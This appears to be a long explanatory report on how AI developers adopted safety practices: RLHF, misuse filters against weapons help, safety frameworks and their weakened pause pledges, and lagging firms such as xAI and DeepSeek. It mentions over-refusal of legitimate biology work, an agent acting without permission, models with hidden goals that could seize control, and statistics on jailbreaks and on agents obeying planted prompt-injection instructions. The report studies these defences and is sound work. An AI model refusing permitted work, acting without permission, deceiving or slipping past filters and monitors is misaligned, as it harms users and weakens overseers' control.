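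Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it towards actions they rate highly. In his view, the basic version had to work before anyone could study better ones. He does not regard every advance in RLHF as an advance in alignment. He expects simple versions to run into trouble because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action, and because a model that behaves well until it can seize control might then act too fast for anyone to correct it.

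Comparing chatbot answers doesn't reveal the two problems that matter most for catastrophic risk. When raters can no longer tell whether a model's work is sound, RLHF rewards work that looks sound. It would also give a model with hidden goals the same scores as a model without them.

A model that follows instructions better is also more useful to a malicious user, unless its developer teaches it which instructions to refuse. During InstructGPT's training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was more toxic than GPT-3 when asked for toxic text.

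The most serious criticism of RLHF is that it sped up the AI race. One person replying to Christiano's post equated ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set Google and Microsoft competing and raised OpenAI's value, and credited most of its success to RLHF. If this is right, RLHF has left less time to learn from each model before the next arrives. Christiano thought RLHF mattered little commercially, since training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. The InstructGPT results are some evidence against his view, since raters preferred the RLHF model's answers to those of a model trained only on examples about 73% of the time.

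Another commenter doubts that the field would have gone without RLHF for long, because John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was already an expert in reinforcement learning and would probably have arrived at the same method or an equally good one. If that is right, the safety researchers who invented RLHF deserve less blame for speeding up the race and less credit for the method's benefits, since they brought both forward by perhaps a year or two.

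RLHF has probably made each model less likely to cause harm through simple misunderstanding, and has given researchers a tool they needed. There is little evidence that it lowers the chance of the worst outcomes. The $10 billion figure is a commenter's guess, and the value of earlier alignment research is just as hard to measure, so nobody can say with confidence whether RLHF has raised or lowered catastrophic risk overall.

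### Anthropic's misuse filters

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough, because people keep finding jailbreaks, ways of phrasing those requests that get around the training. Universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, are the most worrying because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built filters to stop universal jailbreaks. They started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then generated many example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers varied these by translating and rephrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. They trained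 two filters on the results. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. When a new danger appears, the researchers can change the list and retrain the filters.

Anthropic first offered outsiders up to $15,000 to defeat a prototype of its misuse filter. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's public account of the work, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months. None found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

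The researchers then built a version that was cheaper to run and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about one in 260, an increase that was not statistically significant in the sample. They also added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. A company that spent $1 billion a year on running its models would pay $237 million more if it put such filters on all of them.

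In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of its filters for a week. It held for five days, but by the end four of the 339 participants had got through all eight levels, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Attackers had some advantages they would lack in real life: an automatic grader told them at once how well they had done, and Anthropic did not repair the filters during the contest. Still, an outsider found that jailbreak within days, while nobody had found a universal one against the stricter prototype in two months.

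The next version, described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, was much cheaper to run. A small detector checks the model's internal calculations for signs of danger and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger filter, which examines the request and the answer together. The system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses about one harmless request in 2,000. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Cost was an important obstacle to copying the technique, but it has almost gone, at least for developers able to build the newer version.

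### Which developers run filters

At almost the same time, in April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* described a monitor that reasons about whether a conversation poses a biological or chemical risk and can block the answer. OpenAI tried it on 309 unsafe conversations that testers had produced in about a thousand hours, and it missed four. The test did not account for attackers who change their approach after being blocked, so OpenAI relied on human monitoring for such attackers.

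Anthropic deployed its new filters five weeks later, with Claude Opus 4. It had run simpler filters on earlier models, so neither company was clearly first. OpenAI's monitor resembled one it had already built for image generation, which suggests the two companies were working in parallel more than copying each other.

The later designs show better evidence of exchange. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* system card, from July 2025, describes a quick filter that picks out anything about biology and a slower one that decides whether it is dangerous. Together they screened all of the product's traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on a version of Anthropic's filter that needs less computing power, also describes a quick first stage and a slower second one, and it quotes OpenAI's description of the quick filter. Anthropic's researchers may have reached the same design independently,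 since it is a common way to save computing power, but they had certainly read OpenAI's published description.

OpenAI reported that its slower filter caught 84% of the dangerous content on a deliberately difficult test, but that about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI had accepted more false alarms in order to miss less dangerous content. It also bans accounts that seek help with biological weapons, which matters because someone who keeps trying may get past a filter that blocks most individual attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, at least one of 16 attempts would be more likely than not to succeed.

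By August 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI had followed, but they disclosed much less. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on the blog AI Lab Watch, compared the four companies soon after GPT-5 came out. It found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their filters were fairly robust. Google's report mentioned filters but didn't specify that they blocked dangerous answers.

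xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) pointed out at the time. The model card that followed in August described filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products. The essay called xAI's claims dubious, because Grok still answered direct questions about making a nerve agent, though it allowed that the filters might be narrow on purpose. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, gave a little more detail. xAI trained its filters on a mixture of artificial and real requests, and used Grok itself to attack them.

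By April 2026 xAI had hardly narrowed the gap with the leaders. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported that a filter on requests stopped almost all direct questions about restricted biology and chemistry, but it listed real-time monitoring, which OpenAI had been running for a year, among the measures xAI might explore. Results on two other tests got worse. In a public test of whether a model will carry out malicious tasks, the failure rate was 14% for Grok 4 and 30% for Grok 4.20. In a test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 33% against Grok 4.20. xAI may have changed how it ran these tests, and neither measures the weapons filters, but adopting one safeguard did not make xAI more cautious overall.

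xAI may simply weigh the costs differently. Under its newer name, SpaceXAI wrote in 2026 that refusing legitimate biological work can delay the detection of outbreaks, and rated this danger as serious as helping malicious users. Few would deny that such refusals do harm. Treating the two as equal is harder to defend, since a doctor whom one model refuses can ask another model or a colleague, and an engineered pandemic could kill millions.

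It is less clear whether Meta runs a comparable weapons filter on its own assistant. Meta has published filter models that other companies can run alongside Llama, and MediaPost mentions another of its tools, Prompt Guard, from 2024. Prompt Guard looks for attempts to manipulate a model, not for help with a weapon. These tools don't settle the question, which is also open for Alibaba and DeepSeek.

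### Models that people can download

Even if all three companies ran excellent filters, they would protect only the services they host, because these filters are separate programs that run on the developer's computers. Someone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model on their own machine and decide whether to run a filter with it. Meta can recommend its filters to honest businesses, which have good reason to use them, but it cannot make anyone else use them.

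A downloaded model keeps the refusals it learned through RLHF because they are part of its weights, though further training can weaken them. Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data, as OpenAI says it does. That protection also stays with the model, and it may be the more useful of the two for open developers to copy.

Misuse also makes the adoption gap more dangerous, because a malicious user needs only one capable model without good protection. If four developers blocked every dangerous request and a fifth, with an equally capable model, blocked none, an informed attacker would go to the fifth. The four developers' filters would still have delayed misuse until the fifth caught up in ability, giving governments and laboratories time to prepare other defences.

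Hosted filters can also lapse. Anthropic's lapsed for its contractors' chats, even though the company had published more than anyone else about building them.

### Why a costly technique spread quickly

In the spring and summer of 2025, the first four companies to adopt misuse filters each concluded that their best models might give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Most had published a safety framework that called for safeguards at that point. RLHF had no such common trigger, and developers adopted it as they built chatbots. The filters' narrow scope also limited disruption to customers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the filters do not address harms outside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so most customers never notice them.

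The filters also had a commercial use, so they were not purely a burden. Anthropic wrote in February 2025 that filters might allow it to deploy models it considered capable of helping with such weapons. It then released Claude Opus 4 with the filters in place. OpenAI likewise launched ChatGPT Agent after an internal group found that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. The models of risk compensation predict this behaviour, though a company without filters might have released the same model anyway, perhaps after persuading itself that the danger was smaller.

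Commercial value seems to have determined how far each technique spread and how well developers applied it more than how fast it started. Customers notice at once when a chatbot follows instructions badly, but they cannot see whether a weapons filter works, so a developer with a weak one loses no sales. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company had extended its strongest class of safeguards to cover hacking in a general-purpose model, while xAI was still considering real-time monitoring.

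| | RLHF | Filters against biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 2017 in games and simulated robots; March 2022 in a general assistant (OpenAI) | April 2025 for a monitor that blocks answers (OpenAI); simpler filters existed earlier |
| Time to the second developer | One month after InstructGPT (Anthropic) | Five weeks (Anthropic) |
| Time to the fifth developer | At most 18 months (Alibaba or earlier) | Not established; Google and xAI made four within about four months |
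| Non-adopters | None known among frontier developers, though newer methods now do part of the work | Not established for the hosted services of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek; no host's filter binds people who download a model |

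## How published safety frameworks spread and were later weakened

Most of the companies that introduced filters against biological weapons in 2025 had already promised to add safeguards once their models became dangerous enough. They made this promise in safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By the end of 2025, eleven other companies had their own, and California, New York and the European Union had turned the idea into law. Over the same period, some of the leading companies withdrew or qualified their boldest promise, to stop if they could not make a model safe enough.

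### How one threshold works

A safety framework names a dangerous level of ability (a capability threshold), the tests for it, the safeguards a company must have once a model reaches it, and the people who decide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when the company launched its weapons filters, included a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic's procedure had five steps.

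1. Staff run the full tests on any model that is notably more capable than the last one they tested fully. A fourfold rise in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, is enough to require this. So are six months of further training and better ways of using the model.
2. The testers assume that an attacker might jailbreak or steal the model, so they examine a version without the training that makes it refuse.
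3. If they cannot show that the model falls well short of the threshold, the company acts as though the model had crossed it.
4. The company must then have a set of protections called ASL-3. These have to make it highly unlikely that attackers can consistently get dangerous help from the model. They also have to stop most thieves, including criminals and terrorist groups, from stealing its weights, which Anthropic expected to occupy 5–10% of its employees.
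5. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is good enough, and inform the board of directors before the company goes ahead.

If Anthropic could not put the protections in place immediately, it could use temporary measures, such as blocking certain answers. If those failed, it promised to withdraw the model or delete its weights. It also promised to pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was sufficient.

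The third step matters most because it puts the burden of proof on the company. Proving that a model could help someone build a weapon is hard, and a developer that waited for proof might wait too long. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out the danger for its newest model, so it applied the protections. But Anthropic had also written the test, judged the results and kept the power to change the rules. That same month it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. It reasoned that mass misuse was more likely to come through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model.

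### From one company to twelve

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to try the idea. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit of governments in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies have since made the same promise. Meta, Microsoft and several others published theirs in the ten days before the Paris summit. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty companies were by then ten months late.

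Anthropic's example alone led two other companies to publish safety frameworks within eight months, one of them just before the Seoul summit. Companies at the summit then put their names to a shared public promise to publish frameworks by a set date, which led most of the rest to do so. This only partly fits Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", because governments organised the summit where companies wanted to be seen.

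Frameworks modeled on the original often covered less. According to METR, all twelve companies described safeguards for models in use and some form of accountability, and eleven described how they would protect model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven committed to tests designed to reveal a model's full capabilities. Cohere's framework deals largely with more ordinary harms, such as malware and discriminatory answers.

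Thresholds that sound alike can also work differently. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so its baseline stays fixed even as the rest of the industry becomes more dangerous. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a dangerous model might stay below the threshold because a rival's model already offered the same help.

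### What the pledges achieved and what the laws added

Anthropic (2026) reviews the policy's first two and a half years and credits it with making the company build stronger safeguards, encouraging other companies to adopt similar policies and informing legislation. The company is judging itself, but there is good evidence that the policy affected at least its own safeguards. Anthropic turned on its filters when the policy required it to, even though the early ones were expensive.

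Anthropic also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm other companies and governments into acting together, but it admits that this did not happen. Its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

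Laws have since made some of the pledges compulsory. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises these duties for people who work at AI companies. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but requires more detailed frameworks. All three also require incident reports.

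Companies can drop voluntary pledges whenever they like, but California can now fine them for breaking their published frameworks. The maximum fine is low, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the full rules cover. More importantly, California tells companies which subjects to cover but lets them decide how strict to be, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

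Anthropic and OpenAI have both written documents for legal purposes that are separate from their safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May and said its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law. This split will probably leave the most demanding promises outside what a regulator can enforce.

The laws put pressure on companies that might otherwise have settled for a thin framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Meta had declined to sign the EU's code, but the AI Act still requires it to show by other means that it manages the same risks. The pledges produced the template and some early safeguards, and the laws made it harder to go without a framework,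 but neither has yet forced a company to accept a particular level of safety.

### How far the typical framework falls short of the best

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the organisation SaferAI scored the quality of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

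They also calculated the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median. It is close to a direct measurement of the adoption gap, at least for what companies write down. The last column below shows the distance from the median to the peer ceiling as a share of the distance from the median to a perfect score.

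| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling | Share of the shortfall that copying could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% | 69% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% | 42% |
| Identification (finding the dangers) | 16% | 47% | 37% |
| Analysis (how much risk there is and how much is acceptable) | 17% | 39% | 27% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% | 44% |

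Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has the largest gap because companies can borrow it from older industries, while risk analysis for AI may need methods that people are still developing. If so, governance is weak mainly because companies haven't adopted practices that already exist. Banks have had dedicated risk officers and internal audit for decades, but only Anthropic described such an officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Better risk analysis would need new knowledge, and a company that copied the best of its peers would still score only 39%.

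The explanation is persuasive for governance but less so for risk analysis. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company can set a maximum probability of disaster without a scientific breakthrough, although showing that a model stays below it remains unsolved. Companies probably also avoid giving a number because it would look terrible in the press or in court, and research won't change that. Preventing models from escaping human control does look like an unsolved problem, since most of the frameworks describe research directions for it rather than safeguards.

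The scores also measure only whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. Scoring involves judgement, so some scores will be too high by chance, and taking the best of twelve on each of 65 criteria will have raised the peer ceiling somewhat. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But two of their findings do not depend on the exact percentages. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why, and several judged their own risk relative to that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry.

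### How the promise to pause gave way

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety procedures fell behind its models. PC Gamer quoted this passage when Anthropic dropped the promise. In the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it had publicly promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

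The promise had always had an exception, which grew over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version of the policy, from October 2024, also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

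OpenAI put a similar exception in its own framework six months later. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism at the time. Two of the leading developers had now made their safeguards depend partly on what their least careful serious rival did. OpenAI may have taken the idea from Anthropic, or both companies may have responded separately to the same competition.

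Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include security strong enough to keep hostile states from stealing a model, which Anthropic had earlier planned to require of itself. Anthropic kept all its existing protections. According to Williams and Freund, the company has reversed its starting point. It now starts from weaker safeguards for future models and will add more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead, whereas it used to start from strict ones that it could relax if rivals fell short.

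Anthropic also raised one of its thresholds. Before February, the company would have had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the July 2026 text, either a model must be able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or AI must plausibly have doubled the pace of progress. The second condition would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other things slowed down enough to keep overall progress level. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define.

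Anthropic's main argument for version 3 is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if one company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive put it more bluntly, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and noted that the head of Google DeepMind had recently voiced similar concerns. Anthropic adds that a single company may be unable to provide some of the protections its old policy implied. It cites the research institute RAND, which judged that the highest of RAND's own security levels is not yet achievable and will probably require help from national security agencies.

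A commenter in the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates the main argument with numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when the careful company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance when anyone else does, the careful company should keep going unless it can get everyone to slow down. The reasoning is valid, but any company can assume the 80% applies to itself. If they all do, none of them stops, and they create the race that each was trying to avoid. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen.

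A better reason for the change is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a halt, so Anthropic had a motive to find that it had not. Williams and Freund began with a somewhat negative view of version 3 and became more positive, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise thinks it more honourable to break a commitment openly now than silently later, though he regrets that so little of it is left. Still, a company that halts its own product shows governments that it believes its warnings. It will not have the same effect if it reports that the risk is too high and then explains why it went ahead.

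In exchange, Anthropic promised to report on its overall level of risk every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and could match it at similar or lower cost. It will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime. Few companies have come so close to a written commitment to learn from their rivals, though Anthropic decides for itself when the commitment applies.

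By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made them conditional on competitors' actions. As recently as December 2025, METR had quoted Meta's promise that "we will stop development" of a model whose critical risks it could not reduce. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so it is not neutral, but the published texts support its account of Anthropic and OpenAI. Williams and Freund had worried in the spring that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse. Anthropic's change cannot explain OpenAI's exception, which came ten months before Anthropic's version 3. It could explain later changes, but so could the competition that all four companies face.

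### Pauses without a pledge

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, provided the leading companies in several countries, including China, did so together under terms everyone could verify. Neither promised to go first, but each then slowed down on its own for a few weeks.

In the summer, OpenAI slowed the growth of its training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two causes: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" threshold for hacking in its own framework. A published threshold therefore still influenced what OpenAI did, even after the company had qualified its promises. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls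 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI by then considered the framework, written largely in December 2023, out of date for models that can hack by themselves.

Anthropic's delay was longer, at least six weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The main aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

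The delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous models across the industry, since Anthropic's closest competitors are only a few months away and nothing obliges them to wait. It may do more for the safety of Anthropic's own next model, which could be less likely to fail if the extra weeks make it better aligned and harder to steal, whatever competitors do. Amodei's announcement doesn't include enough information to estimate the size of that benefit.

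Outsiders also have trouble telling a deliberate pause from a gap in the training schedule. Another commenter in the same discussion asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and computers for the later stages of training. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. That is a reasonable guess, but an inspection would be more reliable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a standards organisation, had made the same complaint about the summer's slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

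## Developers that adopted safety practices late or not at all

By June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) in China and Mistral in France still had no public safety framework. Z.ai and Mistral had promised one at the Seoul summit and were sixteen months past the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft by the deadline and finished the framework six months later, almost two years after Anthropic published its first safety policy.

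Adopting safety practices late or not at all matters more the closer a developer is to the frontier. A developer whose models are a year behind can copy a safeguard a year late and still have it in time. Late adoption becomes a problem if the developer's models reach a dangerous level of ability before its safeguards are in place.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is the broadest comparison of developers. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from benchmark scores to protection for whistleblowers. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June, and seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Summer 2026 edition was still the newest on the institute's website in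 early December.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |

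The three leaders' scores barely changed between December and July, while the average for the five lower-scoring companies that appear in both editions fell from 1.08 to 0.84. On this measure, the adoption gap between the two groups grew from about 1.3 points to about 1.5.

Some of the change in scores is surely noise. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then more than halved, though its practices probably did not change that much. The institute sets no weights within an area, so each reviewer decides what matters most. The panel of reviewers also changes slightly between editions, and the 2026 edition added indicators for major incidents and military work.

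More fundamentally, the index mostly grades what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor practice from poor transparency and must assume official reports are truthful. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) likewise complain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. They want auditors with access to confidential records to check.

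The institute's campaigning on AI risk affects two of the 37 indicators. One records whether a company endorsed the institute's October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The other records whether the company filled in the institute's survey. A careful company that disagreed with the institute's politics would lose some marks, but these two indicators cannot explain why Anthropic scores eight times as high as Mistral.

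### xAI

In February 2025, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) named tests of dangerous biological knowledge but put an X in place of each threshold, with an example value beside it. The example was 15% for a test of practical virology on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that by May the company had missed its own deadline for a final version. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI released the final framework on 20 August, along with its first model card, an overdue one for Grok 4.

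The final version did set a numerical limit for misalignment. xAI (2025) would accept a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. AI Lab Watch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, and a limit of half is lenient anyway. xAI broke the new policy almost immediately with Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, according to company documents reported in Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

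xAI has since become much more punctual. The card for Grok 4 was about six weeks late. Grok 4.5 reached the public on 9 July 2026, the date in PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), and its card followed on 14 July. For Grok 4.6, in August, the card was online within a day.

The documents have not become more exact, though. xAI revised its framework on 31 December 2025, the day before California's law took effect, and again on 30 June 2026, about a month before the EU could start fining developers of general-purpose models. The June version, xAI (2026), borrows much of its vocabulary from the EU's code. The company promises to release a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it gives no number for any of the four main risks it names. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a score of 65.5% on the virology test, more than four times the draft's example, though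 the comparison is rough because developers score this test in more than one way. In the card's biology chapter, the company calls the model's knowledge "sub-threshold" without stating the threshold. Its safeguards may well be adequate, but outsiders cannot check a model against a threshold the company has not published.

xAI's public incidents show how little it learned from its own mistakes, let alone other people's. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised stricter review. Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler on X after a faulty update to the code around the model. The company had closed one route to the fault and left another open.

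The most serious incident involves sexual images of real people. On 1 December 2026 New Mexico sued xAI, X and Musk, alleging that Grok had produced dozens of such images of people in the state, some of them children. A week earlier, Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) had reported suits by two other attorneys general. According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), the state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the company, though the state's announcement doesn't include the dates of the warnings. It also alleges that the company advertised Grok's ability to make "spicy" content that was prohibited on other AI models. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, xAI knew about the danger, knew that its competitors prohibited such content, and used its own lack of a prohibition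 as a selling point.

However, the images do not explain much of xAI's fall in the index, because the Future of Life Institute had already given the company an F for current harms in December 2025. Its largest drops by July were in information sharing, from C to D, and in governance, from D to F. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition.

Some of its safeguards have improved since then. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes an outside test by the company LatchBio, which hid biological hazards in 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of these tasks but complied with the rest, about two in five. It also completed 64.8% of the harmless tasks, and no other model LatchBio tested scored above 50% on both measures. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026)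 reports that the next model set records on LatchBio's test and on HackerBench, which tests whether a model refuses to help hackers. The HackerBench record is weaker evidence because the test is xAI's own. These results came too late for the index, but a company with a failing grade for its policies can evidently be among the best at one particular safeguard.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot

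Chinese developers publish a good deal about how their models work but much less about how they manage risks. The institute's reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing its models' misaligned tendencies more openly than its peers, and with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. Z.ai answered the survey and has some means of responding to incidents. But the reviewers found almost nothing substantive to assess in any of the three companies' testing for dangerous capabilities. The index does not cover Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 compares how well that model and other Chinese models withstood attacks, but such a comparison is not a policy on what to do if a model becomes dangerous.

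Part of the difference is that Chinese companies answer to the state more than to the public. Since 2023, companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public have had to assess the chatbot's security and register it with the authorities. A technical standard from 2024 requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. Most of the standard concerns what a chatbot might say, such as politically forbidden or discriminatory content, rather than whether it could help build a weapon or escape control. A government framework from September 2025 discusses both dangers, but companies don't have to follow it.

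Industry promises add a little. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments to set up safety teams and test their models by attacking them. One of the index's reviewers dismissed the commitments such companies had signed as "generic and used only as a reference". In the index's July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute cautioned that self-governance and public disclosure are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that companies need them less where the state already regulates. This is a fair defence for not publishing safety documents but a weaker one for not running safety tests, since the Chinese rules do not require the tests that the leading American companies run for biological weapons or loss of control.

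In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published tests of DeepSeek models it had downloaded. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions planted in their task. The department has an interest in making American models look good, and testing a downloaded model leaves out any filters that DeepSeek runs on its own service. But anyone else who downloads the model also gets it without those filters.

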